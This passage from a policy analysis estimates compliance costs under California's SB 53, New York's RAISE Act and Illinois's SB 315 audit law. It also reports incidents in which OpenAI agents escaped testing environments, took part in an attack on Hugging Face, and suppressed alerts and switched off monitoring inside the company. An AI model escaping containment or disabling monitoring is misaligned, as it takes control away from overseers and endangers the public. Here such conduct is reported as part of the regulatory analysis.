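| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice to staff of their rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
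| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |

The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But SB 53 only requires a developer to explain whether and how it deals with each topic. A company can therefore limit its obligations by writing little, though the public or its customers may press it to do more if they notice.

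Two provisions reduce the paperwork. A system card, the document that most leading developers already publish with a new model, counts as a transparency report if it contains the required items. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Three trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed any duty to justify redactions. Someone must review every passage before publication, but a careful company would do that anyway.

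The duty to report incidents covers very few events. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer has to report actual harm from such a risk. It also has to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control, but only if this causes death or injury. Finally, it has to report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke the behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

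OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents during the July attack on Hugging Face, but there are no reports of injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Under SB 53, that leaves only the deception category. A second discovery comes closer to it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawyers and safety researchers would have to decide together whether this showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. Deciding whether to send a report could easily take longer than writing it, since it needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and a note on whether it involved internal use.

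### What legislators removed

SB 53 is a much smaller law than SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what legislators left behind, including the shutdown capability, the safeguards required before training, yearly audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 then shrank further on its way through the legislature. The Assembly committee describes these changes, among others:

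- An early draft required independent audits from 2030. The final text doesn't.
- The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change which companies the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary still includes them, but the committee says that outside testers and auditors no longer qualify.
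- Companies send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state in confidence and don't have to publish them.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

Dropping the audits removed the largest recurring fee. The change to the Attorney General's powers probably saved money too, because a company near a threshold no longer has to plan for the possibility that an official will move the threshold, but nobody could estimate how much.

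The state can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. A single penalty can be at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and the EU's maximum fines are many times higher.

The trade associations still called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could act, and for more flexibility when a company doesn't know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. The 15-day deadline is easier to meet because a developer can send a short report and amend it later. A 60-day correction period would have protected honest companies from fines over a missing page, but it would also have let a company publish nothing until the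 Attorney General complained and still avoid a fine.

### The lawyers' task list

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) warned developers that the whistleblower rules might require changes to personnel policies, employment agreements and internal reporting channels. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, says they must decide what it means to "discover" an incident, because SB 53 starts the 15-day clock at discovery but does not define the term. They must also work out which uses of a model count as deployment, which employees the whistleblower rules cover, and whether the company's insurance is adequate. When the guide appeared, the state's Office of Emergency Services had not set up its official reporting system and offered only contact details.

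Most of this work falls in the first year. The whistleblower rules cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so even a developer with thousands of employees may have to notify fairly few of them.

A dispute with one of those employees could cost more than the paperwork. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to publish a report, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer directly, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If the employee shows that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove that it acted for independent, legitimate reasons. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

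The trade associations argued that California's existing whistleblower law was enough. That law protects employees who report violations of other laws. Before 2026, releasing a dangerous model against the company's own safety policy might not have broken any law, so SB 53 adds protection for employees, which exposes developers to some legal risk.

### What the first year has shown

The public cannot see much of what developers have done under SB 53, because incident reports, whistleblower complaints and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will each publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can check only developers' frameworks and the reports released with new models.

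OpenAI's record is the best documented. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026 to meet the law's requirement. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would put the model in one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards.

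The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then broke SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and its system cards gave no tiers for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy. The Midas Project says this policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its safety work and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements.

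On the facts Forlini reports, the Midas Project has the better argument. SB 53 let OpenAI choose its own rules, and OpenAI chose to assign tiers. An assessment under a different policy might be just as thorough for cyberattacks, but it doesn't contain a loss-of-control tier, so it can't substitute for one. No court has considered the question.

Adding a page of tiers to a system card would have cost almost nothing, but the safeguards attached to a high tier for loss of control could have been expensive. There is no evidence that this expense is why OpenAI left the tiers out. A simpler explanation is that two teams maintained separate documents and nobody reconciled them.

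Three maximum penalties would total $3 million, or 0.02% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If the state instead counted each missing tier as a violation, four risks across three models would bring the maximum to $12 million.

The four risks in OpenAI's framework are the four that the EU Code of Practice requires providers to consider. One of them, harmful manipulation, isn't part of California's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI was probably writing one document for both governments. That saves drafting, but California may be able to enforce promises OpenAI made to satisfy the EU, or OpenAI's lawyers may at least have to argue about whether it can.

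### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

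OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

The remedies may explain why Bonta sued under older laws rather than SB 53, which allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But the state also objects to statements that reached OpenAI's customers, and the total could be far higher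 if each misled customer counted as a violation, since 400 violations would bring one defendant's penalty to $1 million.

Profits would be hard to identify at a company whose costs were more than twice its revenue in 2025. The court order could well be the most expensive part, because if a judge made OpenAI stop some of its training or testing until it had better safeguards, the delay could cost far more than any penalty.

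OpenAI would face much the same suit if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, because Bonta is using laws that applied to the company long before 2026. Most of what it stands to lose therefore belongs in the baseline, not in SB 53's legal exposure. SB 53 may still make such cases easier to win. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim. A published framework also gives the state a written promise to compare with the company's conduct. The complaint already accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

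Litigation also costs money before a case is decided. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the complaint describes OpenAI's response as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the case occupied ten lawyers for a year, at 2,000 hours each and $400 an hour, they would cost $8 million, about seven times the highest estimate below for a year of compliance with the RAISE Act.

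More cases are likely. According to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, Bonta told Reuters in February that his office was building in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme. In the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta argued that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

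### How New York moved towards California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version looked more like SB 1047. It covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power, banned the release of a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its definition of a safety incident was also wider. According to a summary in National Law Review, it included the unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of a technical control, whether or not anyone was hurt.

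Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The law firm Davis Polk says the agreed changes bring it closer to California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states now use the same compute threshold, the same revenue threshold and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. The remaining differences mostly concern who receives the paperwork, and how fast:

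| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years |
| Fee | None | A share of the cost of running the programme |
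| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can add duties | The legislature | The legislature, and the new office by regulation |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices and three contacts. A private company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, along with some former owners from the previous five years. Compiling the list of owners takes effort for a company that has raised money many times through layers of investment funds, but its lawyers will already have most of the information. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, plus any fees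 owed.

New York's 72-hour deadline is the most demanding difference. A company needs lawyers, engineers and a senior manager available at short notice, including at weekends, to decide whether something is a reportable incident. But large developers that sell in Europe already need this, because the EU Code's shortest deadline is two days. For those companies, New York adds another recipient for reports and a slightly different legal test to their existing process.

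### Rinehart's estimate for the RAISE Act

The only published estimate of the RAISE Act's compliance burden is for an older, broader version of the bill. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply, much as he had for the Commerce Department's rule. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

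The estimate has the same weakness as Rinehart's earlier one, because nobody compared the answers with a real company's records. He took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be, but it may equally reflect differences in the models' assumptions about what work to include. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first-year range is equivalent to about 0.5 to 1.5 full-time employees.

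Those hours probably cover reading the law, writing documents, setting up procedures and keeping records. They can't include much safety testing. The Future Society assumed that the internal evaluation of one model would take five people three months, or about 2,600 hours.

The table values the hours at two hourly rates. The lower rate, $100.61, is the lawyer's wage that Rinehart used for the Commerce rule. The higher rate, $400, is an assumed rate for outside counsel or very well-paid technical staff. The percentages are for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large frontier developer.

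| Estimate | Hours | At $100.61 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lowest | 1,070 | $108,000 (0.02%) | $428,000 (0.09%) |
| First year, highest | 2,810 | $283,000 (0.06%) | $1.1 million (0.22%) |
| Later years, lowest | 280 | $28,000 (0.01%) | $112,000 (0.02%) |
| Later years, highest | 1,600 | $161,000 (0.03%) | $640,000 (0.13%) |

Even the highest figure, $1.1 million, is less than 0.25% of revenue for the smallest company that has to meet the full set of duties, and less than 0.01% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

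The law that takes effect in January is narrower than the version Rinehart analyzed with his models. The amendment removed the third-party audits, mandatory testing procedures, whistleblower protection and ban on unreasonably risky models, all of which he had listed among the bill's duties. As a result, his sharpest criticism no longer applies. He had objected that a company whose model had passed an audit would still have to meet a separate "reasonableness" standard before release.

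The amended law also has duties that aren't on his list, including the disclosure statement and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The quarterly summaries could take up a good part of the hours saved elsewhere. Still, the amended law seems unlikely to need more staff time than the top of his range, so $1.1 million is a reasonable upper estimate for the paperwork. That figure excludes the fee to New York and the cost of a lawsuit.

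Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, had argued that it would not require many changes from most AI companies and would mainly remove the incentive to cut corners. Anthropic similarly wrote to the California legislature that SB 53's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. If they are right, developers would bear much of the cost in the table even without these laws.

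### The price of a second, similar law

A developer that already complies with SB 53 does not start from nothing in New York. It can publish the same framework and the same transparency reports. Suppose it needs the following in the first year:

- 100 hours for lawyers to compare the two laws and adjust the company's documents
- 120 hours to shorten the incident procedure to 72 hours and train staff
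- 40 hours to prepare the disclosure statement
- 40 hours to adapt and send four quarterly summaries

These are guesses, but they are deliberately generous for documents that the company has already written once.

added cost = 300 hours × $400 ≈ $120,000

At the lower rate, the cost is about $30,000. The second law costs about 11% as much as Rinehart's highest estimate for the first. In later years the company would mostly send copies and watch for new regulations, so that percentage should fall.

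New York's fee could easily be larger than this. The state will divide the cost of administering the law among large frontier developers, a charge that Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* calls a "pro rata assessment". If the office employed 20 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $5 million a year. Ten companies sharing that equally would pay $500,000 each, more than four times the added staff cost. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be 0.1% of revenue. Whether the state divides the bill equally or by size therefore matters mainly to the smallest companies.

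One framework can satisfy both states' laws, but breaking it can bring a penalty in each state. The allegations against OpenAI illustrate this, although the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Three violations carry a maximum penalty of $3 million in California. If New York treated them as one first violation and two later ones, its maximum would be $7 million. The RAISE Act would add about a tenth to the paperwork but, in this example, raise the maximum total penalty from $3 million to $10 million.

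### Do differing state laws multiply the cost?

The objection to state regulation is that 50 states could write 50 laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said in the same letter that it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations". The arithmetic depends on how much the laws differ. If ten states each passed a completely separate law costing $1.1 million to comply with, a developer would pay about $11 million in the first year. If nine of them copied the tenth, and each copy cost $120,000, the total would be about $2.2 million:

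$1.12 million + 9 × $0.12 million ≈ $2.2 million

For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is the difference between 2.2% and 0.4% of revenue. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the figures are 0.09% and 0.02%. The argument about multiplying costs is therefore strongest for companies that have just crossed the threshold, and fairly weak for the few that spend the most on lobbying about it.

State laws are also unlikely to require entirely separate compliance work. Developers don't train a different model for each state, so where states set different standards for the same thing, a developer will usually adopt the strictest everywhere. For example, a developer that prepares to report every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit. Its costs then depend mostly on the strictest law for each duty, with a smaller amount added for each additional regulator. One strict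 state can therefore raise costs nationwide, and a single audit requirement, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, raises them more than several copies of SB 53 would.

Conflicting laws would be worse, because no single practice could satisfy them all. California's and New York's laws don't conflict. New York adopted California's revenue threshold, dropped its own ban on risky models and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, which is good evidence that states can converge when they want to. SB 53 also prevents a patchwork of local rules within California. It overrides city and county rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary on Plural Policy.

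The two laws may diverge. New York's new office can impose additional reporting and publication requirements, while California would need a new act to do so. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes some of New York's provisions as "a marked departure" from California's. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A developer planning its costs for 2028 can't assume that complying with the second law will still add little cost.

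### Federal preemption

Congress could end the problem by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, the states' laws. In 2025 it tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI and aims for a uniform national policy, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026.

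Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, and he suggested SB 53 as a national standard. The companies want federal rules too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation again on 14 September 2026, the day the press reported the Midas Project's allegations. In the meantime, developers have to comply with California's law, prepare for New York's, and pay lawyers to follow what Washington might do.

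California and New York each let a state agency accept a federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting requirements if the rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer could then report incidents under one federal procedure, but it would still have to meet the states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and pay New York's fee.

The savings from preemption would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal copy of SB 53 would spare developers a second filing, New York's fee and its separate penalties. On the assumptions above, the second filing costs $30,000 to $120,000 in the first year. A ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement would save up to about $1.24 million in first-year paperwork for the two laws together, using the top of Rinehart's range for the first filing, plus New York's fee. The saving would be smaller for a company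 that would publish a framework anyway. A ban might not stop a lawsuit like Bonta's, because unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply to every kind of business. Whether those laws survived would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the ban.

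## Illinois's SB 315 and the cost of independent audits

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first state to require AI developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. This requirement goes significantly further than the California and New York laws, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

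Apart from the audit, SB 315 requires little that a large developer won't already be doing. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws, whistleblower rules like California's and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents like New York's. Developers must also renew a disclosure statement every year, pay a share of the state's administrative costs and publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the framework and reporting duties to need only modest adjustments to existing compliance programmes. If so, the earlier estimate of $120,000 for adding a second, similar law is about right for Illinois too, excluding the state's fee and the audit, which could cost many times as much.

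### Who audits, and what they check

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

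The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether the rule excludes an accounting firm that earns money by installing the developer's models for its own clients. A strict reading would leave developers with fewer firms to choose from.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them unless the developer made promises about them in its framework.

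Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they have published under the Act. They can require the auditor to read documents on their premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct access to models, so developers and auditors may disagree about whether either is necessary.

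In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The report lists the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

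### What happens after a bad finding

A bad audit finding has no automatic consequences. The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, withdraw a model or delay the next one. Akerman, a law firm, compares this approach to federal securities law, which also makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The developer pays for the audit, and a report that describes a deviation would help the Attorney General start a case. A developer will probably use the same framework in Illinois, California and New York, so officials in the other two states could read the published report too. A single breach could then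 cost up to $3 million in first-violation penalties, $1 million in each state.

An audit can also prevent penalties. An auditor who compared OpenAI's 2026 system cards with its Frontier Governance Framework would probably have noticed the missing risk tiers that the Midas Project later complained about. OpenAI could have added them before the next release, or changed the framework and explained why.

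A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law or guidance document instead, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. A federal copy of SB 53 wouldn't qualify because SB 53 doesn't require independent audits.

### California has rules for auditors but no duty to hire one

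California nearly required audits first, but legislators dropped the requirement from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had chosen a start date of 2030 to give what it called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Developers would have had more than four years to prepare, compared with 18 months in Illinois.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum. They may charge market rates, but their fees can't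 depend on their conclusions. SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for having their models certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model had injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That presumption could have been worth far more than an audit fee to a company worried about lawsuits. In the final version, an audit is only relevant evidence, which could help or hurt the developer.

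California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The agency responsible estimated that running an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors would probably pass any registration fees on to their clients, but the registry isn't limited to auditors of frontier models, so frontier developers should bear only a small part of the cost.

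California's criteria may help developers choose an auditor for Illinois, but they need not be published until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

### From reading documents to testing models

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is any good. SB 315 requires a compliance review, so an auditor could conclude that a company kept all its promises even if those promises were too weak to prevent a disaster.

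Compliance reviews also vary widely in depth. A reviewer may look only at how a company says it governs itself, for example in its published policies and organisation charts. A more thorough reviewer asks for internal reports, interviews staff about whether they follow the procedures, and inspects code and monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of depth for voluntary reviews, which are also a useful comparison for the Illinois law.

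| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts | Any independent firm with the required expertise |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Operational and technical evidence as well | Whatever is reasonably necessary |
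| Method | Compare conduct with the framework as written | Turn the framework into a short list of controls | Turn it into a detailed list of controls | Auditing standards, plus a detailed assessment of internal controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report | Summary and redacted report |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas | No delay required |
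| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

A "control" is a specific check that an auditor can confirm. A developer might promise in its framework that only authorised staff can access the model weights. The auditor would turn this into several controls, such as a current list of authorised people, a log of every access, and proof that the developer removes employees from the list when they leave. Writing these controls takes time in the first year, but the auditor can reuse most of them later.

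Illinois requires more to be published than even the comprehensive review does, but it is as lenient as the minimalist review about what happens afterward. This keeps the cost down by avoiding delayed releases.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits to go much further. Their auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would need secure access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff.

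Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The best current audits reach this level, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI. The second level requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so nobody can estimate their cost with any confidence.

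Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could be hired as auditors or evaluators. They know the work well, but their employers might benefit if audits became more common and more thorough.

### A rough price

Homewood and colleagues list a company's costs as the reviewer's fees, senior managers' time to negotiate terms, interviews with employees, and lawyers to decide which documents the reviewer may see. They don't estimate any of these costs. The table therefore gives estimates for three sizes of audit, based on assumed teams and durations.

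The auditors charge $3,000 a day each, the rate The Future Society used for outside experts. For every two days an auditor works, one of the developer's employees spends a day helping, at $200 an hour. The cost of secure access (reading rooms, locked-down computers, background checks and logging) is a guess.

| | Framework check | Audit of internal controls | Deep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit team | 5 people for 30 working days | 10 people for 60 working days | 20 people for 130 working days |
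| Auditor fees | $450,000 | $1.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Developer's staff time | $120,000 | $480,000 | $2.1 million |
| Secure access | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Total | $620,000 | $2.5 million | $10.9 million |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.12% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The Illinois audit probably falls between the first two columns, and is likely closer to the second because the auditor has to assess internal controls in detail. At $2.5 million, it would cost more than twice the highest estimate for a year's paperwork under the RAISE Act, and about 20 times as much as adding another law like SB 53.

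The estimates depend heavily on the auditors' daily rate. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for outside cybersecurity consultants, fees for the middle audit would fall from $1.8 million to about $710,000. As a rough comparison, a routine security report for a software company often costs between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand dollars, while the largest listed companies pay their financial auditors tens of millions a year. The Illinois estimates fall between the two, which seems plausible because the auditor has far fewer records to check than a financial auditor at a global company but needs much rarer skills than a routine security check requires.

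For the smallest companies covered, the audit is the most expensive duty in any of the three state laws, partly because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, some of its costs don't depend on the scope of the review. A company can save money by appointing one employee to deal with the auditor, involving its lawyers early and keeping its safety records in one place. Auditors usually charge more the longer they work, so having to search several departments for a document raises the fee.

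The penalty for skipping the audit may be too low. In the first year it can't exceed $1 million, less than half the estimated cost of a mid-range audit. A company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the penalty, although customers and investors would notice. From the second violation on, the maximum rises to $3 million, slightly more than the audit would cost.

### Fixing what the auditor finds

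The table leaves out the cost of fixing problems that an audit finds, which could range from an afternoon's work to a new security system. Most of this cost comes from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which already require large developers to follow their frameworks. For example, if a company commits in its framework to logging every access to its model weights, those laws already require it to spend money on the logging, and the Illinois audit only makes it more likely that someone will notice if it doesn't.

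The auditor may also recommend improvements beyond what the framework requires. A company can ignore these, but its lawyers may advise against it, because a published recommendation could become evidence if an accident followed. Some developers may respond to audits by promising less. They might write "we use appropriate access controls" instead of "we log every access" because the vaguer claim is harder to disprove. This reduces the risk of a bad finding but makes the audit less useful to everyone else.

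### Too few auditors

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first. Accounting firms may not understand frontier models, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires.

The audits would not require very many people. If ten developers each needed the middle audit, auditors would work 6,000 days a year in total, or about 27 full-time jobs. Ten deep audits would require about 118. Accounting firms could supply many of these people and hire AI specialists for the rest, much as Homewood and colleagues suggest combining a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm. Independent specialists will be hard to find because developers want to hire the same people and can pay them more, and some of those who don't work for a developer may still have financial ties to one.

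A shortage of auditors would first raise prices. If auditors could charge $6,000 a day, fees for the middle audit would double to $3.6 million. The shortage could also lower quality if firms with little knowledge of AI safety took the work. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and setting up a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Illinois has neither. California's registry and criteria may partly make up for this, but Illinois doesn't require its auditors to use them.

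### Security risks

An auditor who learns how a company protects its models could leak that information or lose it to a hacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across all those companies, and the count includes third parties other than auditors, so it doesn't show that audits are especially dangerous. But frontier developers have unusually valuable secrets and face determined attackers.

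Companies can reduce the risk by vetting auditors, recording which files they open, and giving each one access to only part of the information. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security, and a good review may find weaknesses before an attacker does. A compliance audit can avoid the most sensitive material. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company restricts access to its weights by checking the access logs, without seeing the weights themselves. Deep audits are riskier because auditors may need to study the model itself.

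Security measures make the audit slower and more expensive. If auditors can't remove or copy documents, they have to travel to the company and do more of the work there. If these restrictions made the middle audit a quarter longer, fees would rise by $450,000.

### Box-ticking

Auditors may check that documents exist without asking whether anyone is safer. Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the most urgent problems to solve. The Illinois law is vulnerable to it because auditors need to determine only whether a company has substantially complied with rules that it largely wrote itself. The required assessment of internal controls helps, since an auditor has to look at who is in charge and whether they can act. Auditors must also publish their methods, so outsiders can tell a careful audit from a superficial one unless the developer redacts too much.

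Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They suggest combining occasional deep audits with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. This would catch more problems but cost more. If a company released three models a year and each triggered a review the size of the framework check in the table, the reviews would add about $1.9 million a year.

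### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can pick another one the next year. A firm that charges $1.8 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years has $9 million at stake.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people can move between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. The Illinois audit provisions include neither the standard terms nor the waiting periods.

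Illinois could reduce the problem without raising costs much. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way, then choose and pay the auditors itself. Auditors would then no longer depend on the developer for next year's work, although developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets and a state agency might choose poor auditors.

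### Embedded evaluators

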